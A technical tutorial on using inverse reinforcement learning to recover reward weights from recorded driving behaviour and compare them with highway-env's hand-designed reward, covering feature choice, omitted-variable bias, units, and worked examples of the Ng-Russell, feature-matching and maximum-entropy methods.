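# Recovering reward weights from behaviour and comparing them with a hand-designed environment reward

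## Rewards, features and weights

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function is a rule for scoring situations and actions, and these methods look for one under which the behaviour makes sense. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function first, and a program then searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

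People mostly use these methods when nobody has written a reward. Simulators and motion planners, however, usually come with one. This environment reward is often a short list of measured quantities, each with a weight, which is the same form as the output of the inverse method, so an engineer can compare the two lists. Suppose recorded drivers behave as though hard braking carried ten times the penalty the simulator gives it. Either the simulator's weight is wrong or something in the inference is, and finding out which takes more work than computing the weights.

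### States, policies and returns

A state, s, describes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a car on a highway, this includes the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours. An action, a, is one of the choices available in that state, such as moving one lane to the left. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) define a policy, π, as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Other drivers are unpredictable, so one policy can produce many trajectories.

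The reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to each step, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. At γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of rewards, which works when every episode ends, as in most driving tasks. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over the trajectories it produces, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. A reward function therefore ranks all policies, and a different reward function will usually rank them differently. Control engineers minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

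### The linear reward

Most of the work on comparing rewards assumes that the reward is a weighted sum. A feature is a measured quantity, φ₁, φ₂, up to φₖ, and each feature has a weight:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a) = w·φ(s, a)

Abbeel and Ng (2004) made this assumption in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Driving was one of their motivating examples, since a driver trades off speed against following distance, lane preference and other things, and few people could write down the rates at which they do so. Control theorists make the assumption too. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) describes a linear combination of basis functions with unknown weights as the usual starting point for recovering a cost.

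What makes the assumption so useful is a short piece of algebra. The weights are the same at every step of every trajectory, so they come out of both the sum and the average:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = w·μ(π)

Here μ(π) is the vector of feature expectations, the average total of each of the k features over the trajectories that the policy produces, with later steps discounted if γ is below 1. The expected total reward depends on the policy only through μ(π). Policy A therefore beats policy B exactly when w·(μ(A) − μ(B)) is positive, and two policies with the same feature expectations tie whatever the weights are. This is why Abbeel and Ng could guarantee a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, while acknowledging that their algorithm might never recover that reward.

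A linear reward can still depend nonlinearly on state and action, because a feature can be any function of them, such as the square of the speed or a flag for when the gap to the car in front is below two seconds. The reward is limited mainly by which features are included. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that an agent trained on a reward is indifferent to whatever the reward's designers left out.

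A single weight means little by itself, because doubling all the weights leaves every ranking unchanged. The ratio of two weights, called the trade-off rate, is informative because it shows how much one feature is worth in units of another.

### A real environment reward

The driving simulator highway-env is a convenient specimen because its reward is short and public. In its basic task one car drives among 50 others on a four-lane highway for up to 40 seconds and makes one decision a second. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page lists these default weights:

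| Term | What it measures at each step | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 if the car has crashed, otherwise 0 | −1 |
| High speed | forward speed, with 20 to 30 m/s mapped onto 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Right lane | 0 in the leftmost lane, rising to 1 in the rightmost | 0.1 |
| Lane change | each lane-change action | 0 |

Driving at 30 m/s instead of 20 earns an extra 0.4, and driving in the rightmost lane instead of the leftmost earns an extra 0.1, the same as going 2.5 m/s faster. The collision term is as large as the extra reward from driving at 30 m/s instead of 20 for 2.5 seconds. Speeds below 20 m/s count as 0 and those above 30 as 1, so going faster within either range adds no reward.

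The reward the environment returns differs slightly from the one in the configuration. In the source code, which the Farama Foundation also publishes, the function that computes the terms returns no lane-change term, so changing that weight from 0 has no effect. The code also rescales the weighted sum r by default, so that −1 becomes 0 and the best possible step, 0.5, becomes 1. It then multiplies the result by a flag that is 1 on the road and 0 off it. For a car that stays on the road, the reward received is (r + 1)/1.5.

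The maintainers justify the rescaling on the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page by saying that "the optimal policy is invariant by scaling and shifting rewards". Scaling by a positive number never changes the optimal policy, but shifting can when episodes differ in length, as they do here because a crash ends the episode. An invented example shows how much this matters. A steady policy drives at 25 m/s in the rightmost lane and never crashes. A hurried policy drives at 30 m/s in the leftmost lane and crashes at the twentieth second in one episode out of five. With no discounting, their feature expectations and values are as follows.

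| Policy | Collision | High speed | Right lane | Seconds driven | Value, weights as listed | Value, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 12.0 | 34.7 |
| Hurried | 0.2 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 14.2 | 33.5 |

Under the listed weights, the hurried policy scores higher, with 0.4 × 36 − 0.2 = 14.2 against 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 12 for the steady policy. After rescaling, the steady policy scores higher. The shift in effect adds another feature, time spent driving, with a weight of about 0.67 per second, and the rescaling shrinks the other three weights to −0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. The maintainers want something like this, since they forbid negative rewards because they fear an agent would crash early to stop its losses. But anyone who compares fitted weights with the −1, 0.4 and 0.1 in the configuration is comparing them with a reward that no agent in the default simulator receives.

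On the same page, the maintainers write that they do not address the problem of choosing a reward that yields realistic driving. They deliberately leave out following distance and expect a safe gap to emerge anyway, because the car in front may brake at any time. So a missing term does not by itself show that the designers forgot something, and a simple reward may never have been meant as a full account of good driving.

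### Where the inverse question came from

Control theorists were the first to ask what objective a given behaviour optimises. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and the constraints of a problem and looked for the criterion function, or functions, that lead to that policy. A year later Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave the question its classic form: given a control law, find every performance index for which that law is optimal. He answered it only for systems with linear dynamics, a linear control law, a single control variable and quadratic costs. He showed that a stable control law is optimal for some such cost if and only if its return difference (one plus the gain around the feedback loop) has absolute value at least one at every frequency.

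Kalman wanted to connect the new theory of optimal control with the older engineering view of feedback as a way to make a system less sensitive to variations in its components. His result identifies which controllers could be optimal for some performance index, but he was not trying to learn what anybody wanted. Other engineers then applied the inverse problem to human operators of manual controls. They assumed that the operator was trying to optimise something, so the unknown index now represented that person's goal.

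Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page conference paper, brought the question of how to infer rewards from behaviour into machine learning. One reason to ask it was that observers cannot look up the reward function of a human or animal, so they have to infer it to model either as a reward-seeking learner. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms and described two uses for them, which were finding out what reward a natural system is optimising and apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's example. Rewards suit apprenticeship learning because they are usually shorter than policies and still apply after changes in the surroundings that would make a copied policy useless. Ng and Russell also found that many different rewards explain the same behaviour,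 which has remained a difficulty for the field.

The two traditions have since partly merged. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) treats Kalman, Bellman and Kalaba, and Ng and Russell as contributors to one problem. None of these founding questions involved a reward that somebody had already written and might have got wrong. Using the method to audit such a reward came later, and it requires some distinctions that the founders did not need.

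### From a difference to a verdict

Four different things can go by the name of "the reward" in such an audit.

The intended objective is what the designers want done, whether or not anyone has written it down. In driving, it would include progress, safety, the law, comfort, fuel and the interests of people outside the car. The environment reward is the function in the code, such as the rescaled sum above. The demonstrator's reward is whatever the person or agent who produced the recorded behaviour was pursuing, if they were pursuing any one thing. The fitted weights are the inverse method's estimate of the demonstrator's reward.

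An analyst can read the environment reward from the source code and the fitted weights from the program's output. The other two are out of sight. Yet reward misspecification, the fault the analyst hopes to detect, is a mismatch between the environment reward and the intended objective that changes which behaviour is best. The comparison sets the environment reward against the fitted weights, and the verdict concerns the environment reward and the intended objective. To get from one to the other, the fitted weights have to stand in for the intended objective, and that takes several premises:

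- The demonstrator was pursuing the intended objective, at least in the situations recorded. A driver who learned in Britain may keep to the left out of habit, and the fit will then return a negative weight on the right lane that says nothing about what the simulator's designers ought to want.
- The demonstrator model, meaning the assumed rule that links a reward to the behaviour it produces, is close to the truth. If the method assumes perfect choices and the driver was tired, the driver's mistakes turn up in the weights as preferences.
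- The features include what the demonstrator was responding to. Someone who slows down to save fuel will look, in a model without fuel, like someone who dislikes speed.
- The recorded behaviour is varied and plentiful enough to settle the trade-off rates under comparison. Otherwise the analyst may be looking at one of many weight vectors that fit equally well.
- The two sets of weights refer to the same features in the same units, under the same discount factor and the same rule for ending an episode. The rescaling in highway-env shows how easily this one fails.
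- The difference changes which behaviour is best. Two weight vectors can look quite unlike and still favour the same policy.

If any of these fails, the verdict may be wrong even if the difference is real. Agreement between the weights does not show that the environment reward is correct either. The demonstrator may have overlooked the same things as the designers, or may be a program trained on the environment reward. In the latter case, good agreement is evidence that the fitting works, but not evidence about what the designers wanted.

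Some of these premises are easier to check than others. Units and episode rules are in the code. An analyst can vary the features, the amount of data and the demonstrator model and see whether the weights change. It is harder to check whether the demonstrator wanted what the designers want, because driving data doesn't show what the designers want and somebody has to ask them. Even their answers may not settle the question. Knox and colleagues, who found flaws in most of the published driving rewards they examined, list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and they knew of no research on how to measure how well a reward matches these people's interests. For a task like driving, then, there may be no settled objective to estimate, because the interested parties have yet to agree on one.

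## Choosing the features and the demonstrations

Before fitting any weights, the analyst must choose which features the reward may contain, their units, and whose behaviour to record. No fitting method can make up for a bad choice, because fitting can only find rewards that the chosen features can express.

### Starting from the written reward

The feature list should include every term of the environment reward, measured exactly as the code measures it. The default weights are then among the candidates the method searches, so the analyst can measure how well they explain the recorded behaviour and compare them with the fitted weights one by one. If a term is missing, no weights can reproduce the environment reward, so the two rewards will differ whatever the data are.

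In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) trained programs on the written rewards of four simulated robots and then tried to recover those rewards from the programs' behaviour. The written rewards increase with distance moved forward and penalise high torques, but the recorded states included neither forward position nor torque, so the researchers built their features from velocities and joint angles. For one robot, the recovered and written rewards of 150 trajectories correlated at 0.78. That is encouraging, but the recovered reward had no torque weight to compare with the written one.

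Copying the terms from a configuration file is not enough either, because part of the reward often sits in the code around them. In highway-env, four rules matter:

| Rule in the code | Effect on the reward received | What the feature list needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | adds about 0.67 per second driven | seconds driven, as a feature |
| Clipping | ignores speed differences below 20 or above 30 m/s | the clipped speed, not the raw speed |
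| On-road flag | sets the whole reward to 0 off the road | every feature multiplied by the flag |
| Ending at a crash | removes all later reward | recordings that end at the same point |

The last rule is the easiest to miss because it is not in the reward function. After rescaling, the hurried policy from the earlier example earns about 0.93 per second, so its crash at the twentieth second loses about 18.7 in later reward, 28 times the written penalty of 0.67. If the analyst fits weights to clips of real traffic that all run for a fixed time, the fitted collision weight has to account for the drivers' whole aversion to crashing. Comparing that weight with −0.67 may make the simulator look reckless, even though a crash there lowers total reward by about 19.

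### Features the designers left out

Highway-env has no term for following distance. Suppose an analyst fits only the simulator's own features to a driver who does mind tailgating. On a busy road, this driver can stay at 20 m/s or drive at 30 for the next ten seconds. Driving faster adds 10 to the high-speed total and also adds 5 seconds of close following, meaning less than two seconds behind the car in front. The driver's true weights are 0.4 for high speed, the same as the simulator's, and −0.6 for each second of close following. Driving faster is then worth

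0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1

Suppose also that the driver follows Boltzmann choice, a rule that makes better options more likely but not certain. In its simplest form, the log-odds of one option over another equal the difference in their rewards, so a difference of 1 means the driver speeds up 73% of the time. A model with speed as its only feature fits that 73% by giving each of the 10 units of speed a weight of 0.1. The simulator's speed weight is right but its reward lacks a term, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the simulator overvalues speed fourfold.

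This is omitted-variable bias. *Long Story Short* (2021) defines it, for linear models, as the difference between a coefficient in a "short" regression, which leaves a variable out, and the same coefficient in a "long" regression, which includes it. The lecture notes *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) give the formula, which in the notation used here is

fitted w₁ = true w₁ + δ × true w₂

where δ is how much the omitted feature rises for each unit of the included one. On the busy road δ is 0.5, and 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.1. On an empty road δ is 0 and the fit returns the correct 0.4. In traffic so dense that driving faster means 8 seconds of close following, the fit returns −0.08, and the driver appears to dislike speed. The driver's preferences are the same on all three roads.

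If half the choices come from the empty road and half from the busy one, the speed-only model predicts that the driver speeds up 86% of the time on both. The true figures are 98% on the empty road and 73% on the busy one. This poor fit shows that the model is missing something. Data from the busy road alone would not show this, because the speed-only model fits those data perfectly. The fitted weight is 0.18, while the formula with the average δ gives 0.25, so for choice models the formula is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

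Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, used this kind of misfit as a warning signal. Their method estimates the weights together with a number, β, that measures how closely the demonstrator's movements follow the reward. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup, and the features are efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup near the table, the method gave the most probability to the right weights with a high β. When the demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, which none of the features measured, the method spread probability almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the signal can fail when the available features explain the behaviour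 fairly well, because the effect of the missing feature then looks like slight noise.

The analyst needs candidate features to add and a way to test them. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) tested a courtesy term, which measures how much a car's behaviour raises another driver's costs above what they would otherwise have been. They fitted weights to recorded highway driving and found that including courtesy brought the predicted trajectories significantly closer to the real ones. This is good evidence that the drivers responded to something like courtesy, though any feature closely correlated with it might have improved the predictions as much.

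Including every feature that comes to mind can also cause problems. *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data* (2022) points out that, in a finite sample, irrelevant attributes can make the estimates for the relevant ones less precise, so an analyst is more likely to miss a real effect.

### Near-duplicate features

Suppose the analyst now adds close following twice, once as time spent less than two seconds behind the car in front and once as time spent less than 50 metres behind it. At 25 m/s the two features are always equal, so the reward depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of −0.6 and 0 therefore predict the same behaviour as −0.3 and −0.3, or −1.6 and +1. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally that, for linear rewards, two weight vectors produce the same distribution of trajectories if and only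 if they differ only in directions along which the fitting objective is flat. Raising one duplicate feature's weight and lowering the other's by the same amount moves the weights in such a direction.

Near-duplicates are more common, and linear regression illustrates their effect. If two standardised features correlate at 0.99, the standard error of each weight is about seven times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, but the standard error of the weights' sum is about 30% smaller. In a second sample from the same drivers, the two weights might easily swap signs while their sum hardly changed.

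Bondade (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable and Reliable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease*, ran into the problem with typing data from 85 people, 42 of them with Parkinson's disease. Two of the four terms in the first version of the reward, effort and smoothness, compared each keystroke's timing with the recent average and the previous keystroke, respectively. Those two reference points are usually close together, so the terms correlated at 1.000 in typical contexts and the fit divided the weight between them almost arbitrarily. Bondade merged them into one term.

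The diagnosis is sound, but the evidence that merging fixed the problems is weak. Bondade reports that the speed weight was unexpectedly positive for 17.6% of subjects before the merger and negative for 77% afterwards, so there were more exceptions than before. Bondade also interprets a negative weight as a dislike of fast movement in some places and as a preference for faster typing in others. Speed and the merged term still had a correlation of 0.946.

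For an audit, the simplest remedy is to keep only the version of the feature that appears in the environment reward, or to keep both versions and compare only the sum of their weights. Dropping one is harmless only if the two vary together wherever the reward will be used.

### Units and scale

In highway-env, speed has a weight of 0.4, four times the right-lane weight of 0.1, with speed in units of 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. If speed is measured in km/h, the same reward function has a speed weight of 0.011, a ninth of the right-lane weight. A feature with a large weight may therefore barely matter, because importance depends on the weight multiplied by how much the feature differs between the driver's options. Going from 20 to 30 m/s changes the reward by 0.4 whichever unit is used for speed.

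Researchers often rescale the features for this reason. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) divides each driving feature by its largest value in the dataset, so that all features lie between 0 and 1. The weights then depend on the dataset. If one reckless driver raises the top recorded speed from 35 to 50 m/s, the speed weight rises by 43% even though nobody's preferences have changed. The analyst has to convert the fitted weights back to the original units, or rescale the default weights in the same way, before comparing the two.

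Dividing a feature by a constant is safe if the analyst records the constant. Many standardisation routines also subtract the feature's average, which shifts the reward at every step and can reorder policies, as highway-env's rescaling did. Including seconds driven as a feature solves this problem because its weight can offset the shift.

Units can also affect the fit itself. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) follows the common practice of penalising the squared weights to prevent overfitting. The same preference for speed incurs 1,296 times as large a penalty in units of 36 km/h as in units of 1 km/h. The choice of units therefore partly determines which preferences the penalty shrinks towards zero.

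### Letting a program choose

Two recent systems automate the choice of features. *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) gives GPT-4o, a vision-language model, the simulator's code, a task description and pictures of a demonstration, and asks it to write the features. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights and trains a policy. GPT-4o then receives the average of each feature in the demonstrations and in the learned behaviour, and revises its features.

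The prompt for that revision gives GPT-4o two useful rules of thumb. If a feature's average differs a lot between the demonstrations and the learned behaviour, the fit cannot match the feature as written, and GPT-4o should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. If a feature's weight is near zero, the feature may be unnecessary.

In one of their cases, revising the features changed the sign of a weight. The first features for a running humanoid robot were forward velocity, uprightness and heading, and uprightness got a weight of −0.107. GPT-4o then changed the scales and added sideways velocity, and the weight on uprightness became +0.253. An analyst who stopped after the first round might have reported that the demonstrator preferred to lean. Both sets of weights were provisional, however, because neither fit fully matched the demonstrations. The learned policies lasted about 691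 and 932 steps on average, compared with the demonstrator's 1,000.

ELEMENTAL beat EUREKA, a system in which a language model writes the whole reward, on eight of nine simulated robot tasks, by 42.3% on average. Chen and colleagues took the best of three runs and counted the gain as 100% on the one task where EUREKA never produced a reward that ran. Removing the revision step lowered the score on all nine tasks, from 8.49 to 5.05 for a four-legged robot and from 22.97 to 0.02 for one of the robot hands. This supports revising features in general, but it does not test either rule separately, and the scores measure success at the task, not the accuracy of the weights. An audit should also apply the second rule only to added features, because discarding a term of the environment reward for its near-zero weight would lose a finding.

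Baimukashev and colleagues choose features with statistics instead of a language model. Their candidate features are the state variables and products of up to three of them, which gives 1,139 candidates for a robot with 17 state variables. They estimate from the data how probable each trajectory is. Under Boltzmann choice, a trajectory's log-probability rises with its reward, so they use the log-probability in place of the unknown reward. They rank the candidates by how strongly each is related to the log-probability, keep the top few and fit the weights. The table gives the average written reward earned by policies trained on the fitted rewards.

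| Robot | Hand-picked features | All state variables | Automatic selection | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,095 | 1,681 | 2,236 | 1,970 |
| Hopper | 975 | 1,222 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
| Walker2d | 1,233 | 1,157 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,991 | 4,923 | 5,514 | 6,806 |

Automatic selection beat the alternatives on all four robots, with only 10 to 20 weights. On three of them it reached 73% to 81% of the demonstrator's score. On the fourth, Ant, it scored higher than the demonstrator, but the scores vary too much between runs for that lead to be meaningful. However, the method scores each candidate on its own, so near-duplicates can all rank highly. A trajectory may also be common because physics makes it hard to avoid, rather than because the demonstrator prefers it. The method seems best suited to suggesting additions to a list that already contains the written terms.

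### Whose behaviour to record

Both systems learned from demonstrations by programs trained with reinforcement learning. That works for testing the method, but an audit usually needs human demonstrators.

The demonstrators should be skilled enough to do what they want. Bondade's model treats every typist as choosing among the same five speeds, so it cannot distinguish typists who are unable to move their hands fast from those who prefer not to. The analyst should also find out what the demonstrators were told and how they were paid, because a delivery driver paid by the parcel will show a preference for speed that is partly the employer's. The recording should include the information the demonstrators acted on. If it covers only the nearest car, a driver who brakes on seeing brake lights three cars ahead will seem to brake for no reason.

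Pooling demonstrations from several people is risky when they want different things. Huang and colleagues fitted separate weights to individual drivers and one common set to all of them, and the separate weights better predicted driving in new situations. A common set may describe a compromise that none of the drivers would choose. Even a perfect account of how people drive may not be the right standard for autonomous cars. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might want these cars to be more courteous than human drivers, particularly when they carry no passengers.

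The recordings should also cover varied situations, which is more useful than adding hours on the same road. In the tailgating example, the missing feature became apparent only on the empty road. Variety also helps avoid the problem of a feature that never changes in the data, which therefore can't be used to estimate its weight. The most useful situations are those that separate features which usually change together, such as a fast road with little traffic or a slow one where cars bunch up.

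## Fitting the weights

A fitting method needs the features, the demonstrations and a way to predict the results of actions the demonstrator did not take. It then searches for weights that make the recorded behaviour better, or more probable, than the alternatives. The four classical methods do this differently and can return different weights from the same recordings. An invented example, small enough to solve by hand, shows the differences.

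One hundred drivers each come up behind a slower car on a highway and choose one of three manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Speed gain | Hard brakings | Drivers who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Follow | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Slow lane | 0 | 0 | 20 |

On average, a driver gains 1.0 unit of speed and brakes hard 0.2 times. The analyst wants to find two weights, θ₁ for speed gain and θ₂ for hard braking. The most important result is the trade-off rate between them, measured in units of speed gain per hard-braking event.

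### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell begin *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by describing every reward under which a given policy is optimal. The inputs are the whole policy, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and the discount factor. Let r be the list of unknown rewards, one per state. The matrix P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and Pₐ holds them for some other action a. The policy is optimal if and only if

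P_π V ≥ Pₐ V for every action a, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r

V is the list of state values, so the inequality requires that, in each state, the policy's action lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those reached by any other action. The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, derive this condition from the definition of an optimal policy. V is linear in r, so each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

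A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, and so do many others. Ng and Russell choose the one that maximises the margin between the policy's action and the next best one, summed over the states, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. They also cap each reward, since otherwise the margin could grow without limit. This is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly. When there are too many states to list, they write the reward as a weighted sum of features, and the output is a set of weights.

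In the running example, most drivers follow, so we treat following as the optimal policy. We restrict each weight to between −1 and 1 and omit the size penalty. Following beats overtaking by −θ₁ − θ₂ and beats the slow lane by θ₁. Making the smaller of these margins as large as possible gives θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −1, where both margins equal 0.5. With these weights, one hard braking cancels the reward from two units of speed gain.

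However, the drivers' behaviour had very little effect on that rate. Any rate above 1 makes following optimal, and the preference for wide margins sets it at 2. The rate would be the same if 98 drivers had followed, or only 34, because the method has to treat those who didn't follow as mistaken.

Analysts rarely know a demonstrator's whole policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes another version that Ng and Russell gave for this case, which uses sampled trajectories and a linear reward. This version compares the demonstrator's average features with those of other policies, fits weights that favour the demonstrator, finds the best policy under those weights, and repeats with that policy added to the comparison.

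### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng turned this loop into a method with a guarantee. The inputs are the features, a simulator or model of the environment, and the expert's feature expectations, which the analyst estimates by averaging over the demonstrations. The steps are:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of total length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
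3. Stop if that margin is below a small threshold ε.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy under the new weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The output is a list of policies. The user can pick one by hand, or mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each trajectory so that the average features come within ε of the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version of step 2, called the projection method. It keeps a mixture of the policies found so far and sets the next weights to the expert's average features minus the mixture's. The table shows this version on the running example, starting from a policy that always takes the slow lane.

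| Round | Weight on speed gain | Weight on hard braking | Best manoeuvre | Distance from the drivers' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.200 | Overtake | 1.020 |
| 2 | 0.120 | −0.240 | Follow | 0.268 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.014 | Overtake | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.012 | −0.016 | Follow | 0.020 |

The mixture quickly comes to resemble the drivers, but the weight on hard braking changes sign in every round. The weights only give the direction in which the current mixture has to move to match the drivers more closely. In round 3 the mixture contained slightly too little of both features, so both weights were positive. The positive weight on hard braking doesn't mean that the drivers enjoy it. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* aptly describes the "reward function" in each round as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far.

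After round 2, the list contains all three manoeuvres, and mixing them in proportions of 20%, 60% and 20% reproduces the drivers' behaviour exactly. No weights can then make the drivers' average score higher than all three manoeuvres, so step 2 in its original form would return weights of zero, which contain no information.

The guarantee still holds because two policies whose feature expectations are within ε of each other differ in value by at most ε under any weights of length 1 or less, including the expert's. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on 128-by-128 grids, measuring how close its policies came to the expert's feature expectations and how much reward they earned. Both measures suit apprenticeship learning, but an audit needs the weights themselves.

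### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of trajectories can have the same average features, and Abbeel and Ng have no rule for choosing among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) supplies one. It chooses the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among those matching the demonstrated averages, which means it spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons that the features do not support.

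The weights come out of this choice. Let f(τ) be the feature totals of trajectory τ, and let f̃ be their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(τ) ln P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1. The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint: one number for each feature, collected in the vector θ, and one more, ν, for the probabilities' sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

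−ln P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + ν = 0

so P(τ) is exp(θ·f(τ)) times a constant. The probabilities have to add up to 1, which fixes the constant:

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

Z is called the partition function. The formula is Boltzmann choice among whole trajectories, with θ·f(τ) as the total reward.

The derivation therefore allows two interpretations of θ. In the first, the weights are only the multipliers needed to match averages in the data, and they imply nothing about motives. In the second, the probability that the demonstrator chooses a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward, and the weights estimate that reward. An audit relies on the second interpretation, which makes an assumption about how people choose that the entropy argument does not support.

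It remains to find θ. The average log-probability of the demonstrations under the formula is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ)

The derivative of the first term is f̃. The derivative of ln Z is (1/Z) Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)), which is Σ P(τ) f(τ), the average features the model expects. Hence

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

The gradient is the average demonstrated features minus the features the model expects. If the drivers brake hard less often than the model predicts, the braking weight should go down. At the maximum the two averages agree, so the method keeps Abbeel and Ng's guarantee and returns a single set of weights. The second derivative of L is minus the covariance matrix of the features, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one.

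### Fitting the hundred drivers

With three manoeuvres, the analyst can skip the search. Log-odds equal differences in reward under Boltzmann choice, so comparing following with the slow lane, and then overtaking with the slow lane, gives

θ₁ = ln(60/20) = ln 3 = 1.10

2θ₁ + θ₂ = ln(20/20) = 0, so θ₂ = −2.20

Under the maximum entropy weights, one hard braking cancels out two units of speed gain. Ng and Russell's method gave the same rate of 2, but by coincidence. If 30 drivers had overtaken and 10 had taken the slow lane, the maximum entropy rate would be about 1.4, while Ng and Russell's would still be 2.

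The fit reproduces the three shares exactly because two weights are enough to match any two independent ratios. An exact fit is therefore no evidence that the drivers follow Boltzmann choice or that these are the right features.

Larger problems require the gradient. The table starts from zero weights and adds the whole gradient at each step.

| Step | θ₁ | θ₂ | Overtake | Follow | Slow lane | Gradient |
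|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | (0, −0.133) |
| 1 | 0 | −0.133 | 30% | 35% | 35% | (0.043, −0.104) |
| 2 | 0.043 | −0.238 | 30% | 36% | 34% | (0.048, −0.096) |
| 3 | 0.092 | −0.334 | 29% | 37% | 34% | (0.047, −0.091) |
| 100 | 1.09 | −2.18 | 20% | 60% | 20% | close to 0 |

At step 0 the model spreads the drivers evenly, which already gives the correct average speed gain of 1.0, so the speed weight does not move. It starts to rise only after the braking penalty makes overtaking rarer and lowers the expected speed gain below 1.0. The fit converges slowly because the two features tend to rise together. An audit should not stop the fit early, because after three steps the ratio of the weights implies that one hard braking offsets 3.6 units of speed gain, nearly twice the correct figure. The analyst should check that the gradient is close to zero and that more steps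 no longer change the trade-off rates.

### Backward and forward passes

In highway-env, choosing one of five actions each second for 40 seconds gives about 10²⁸ possible sequences, too many for any computer to add up Z one trajectory at a time. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this with two passes through the states. The backward pass calculates how much of Z lies ahead of each state, and the forward pass uses the results to calculate how often the model visits each state.

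The running example shows how the passes work if the drivers decide in two stages. They first either move to the slow lane or stay in the faster one, and staying adds one unit of speed. Those who stay then either follow or overtake, and overtaking adds a second unit of speed and one instance of hard braking. At the fitted weights, staying adds 1.10 to the reward, and overtaking adds 1.10 − 2.20 = −1.10.

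The backward pass starts from the end. For a driver who has stayed in the faster lane, following contributes e⁰ = 1 and overtaking contributes e^(−1.10) = 1/3, for a total of 4/3. At the start, staying contributes e^(1.10) × 4/3 = 4 and choosing the slow lane contributes 1, so Z = 5. Dividing each contribution by its total gives the probability of each action. Drivers stay with probability 4/5, and those who have stayed overtake with probability 1/4.

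The forward pass multiplies these probabilities from the start onwards. The model puts 80% of drivers in the faster lane, where a quarter of them overtake, so 20% overtake, 60% follow and 20% take the slow lane. The expected features are 1.0 and 0.2, the same as the drivers', so the gradient is zero.

In a larger environment the calculation at each state is the same:

Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Z(next state), Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a), P(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s)

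The work grows with the number of states, actions and time steps, and no longer with the number of trajectories.

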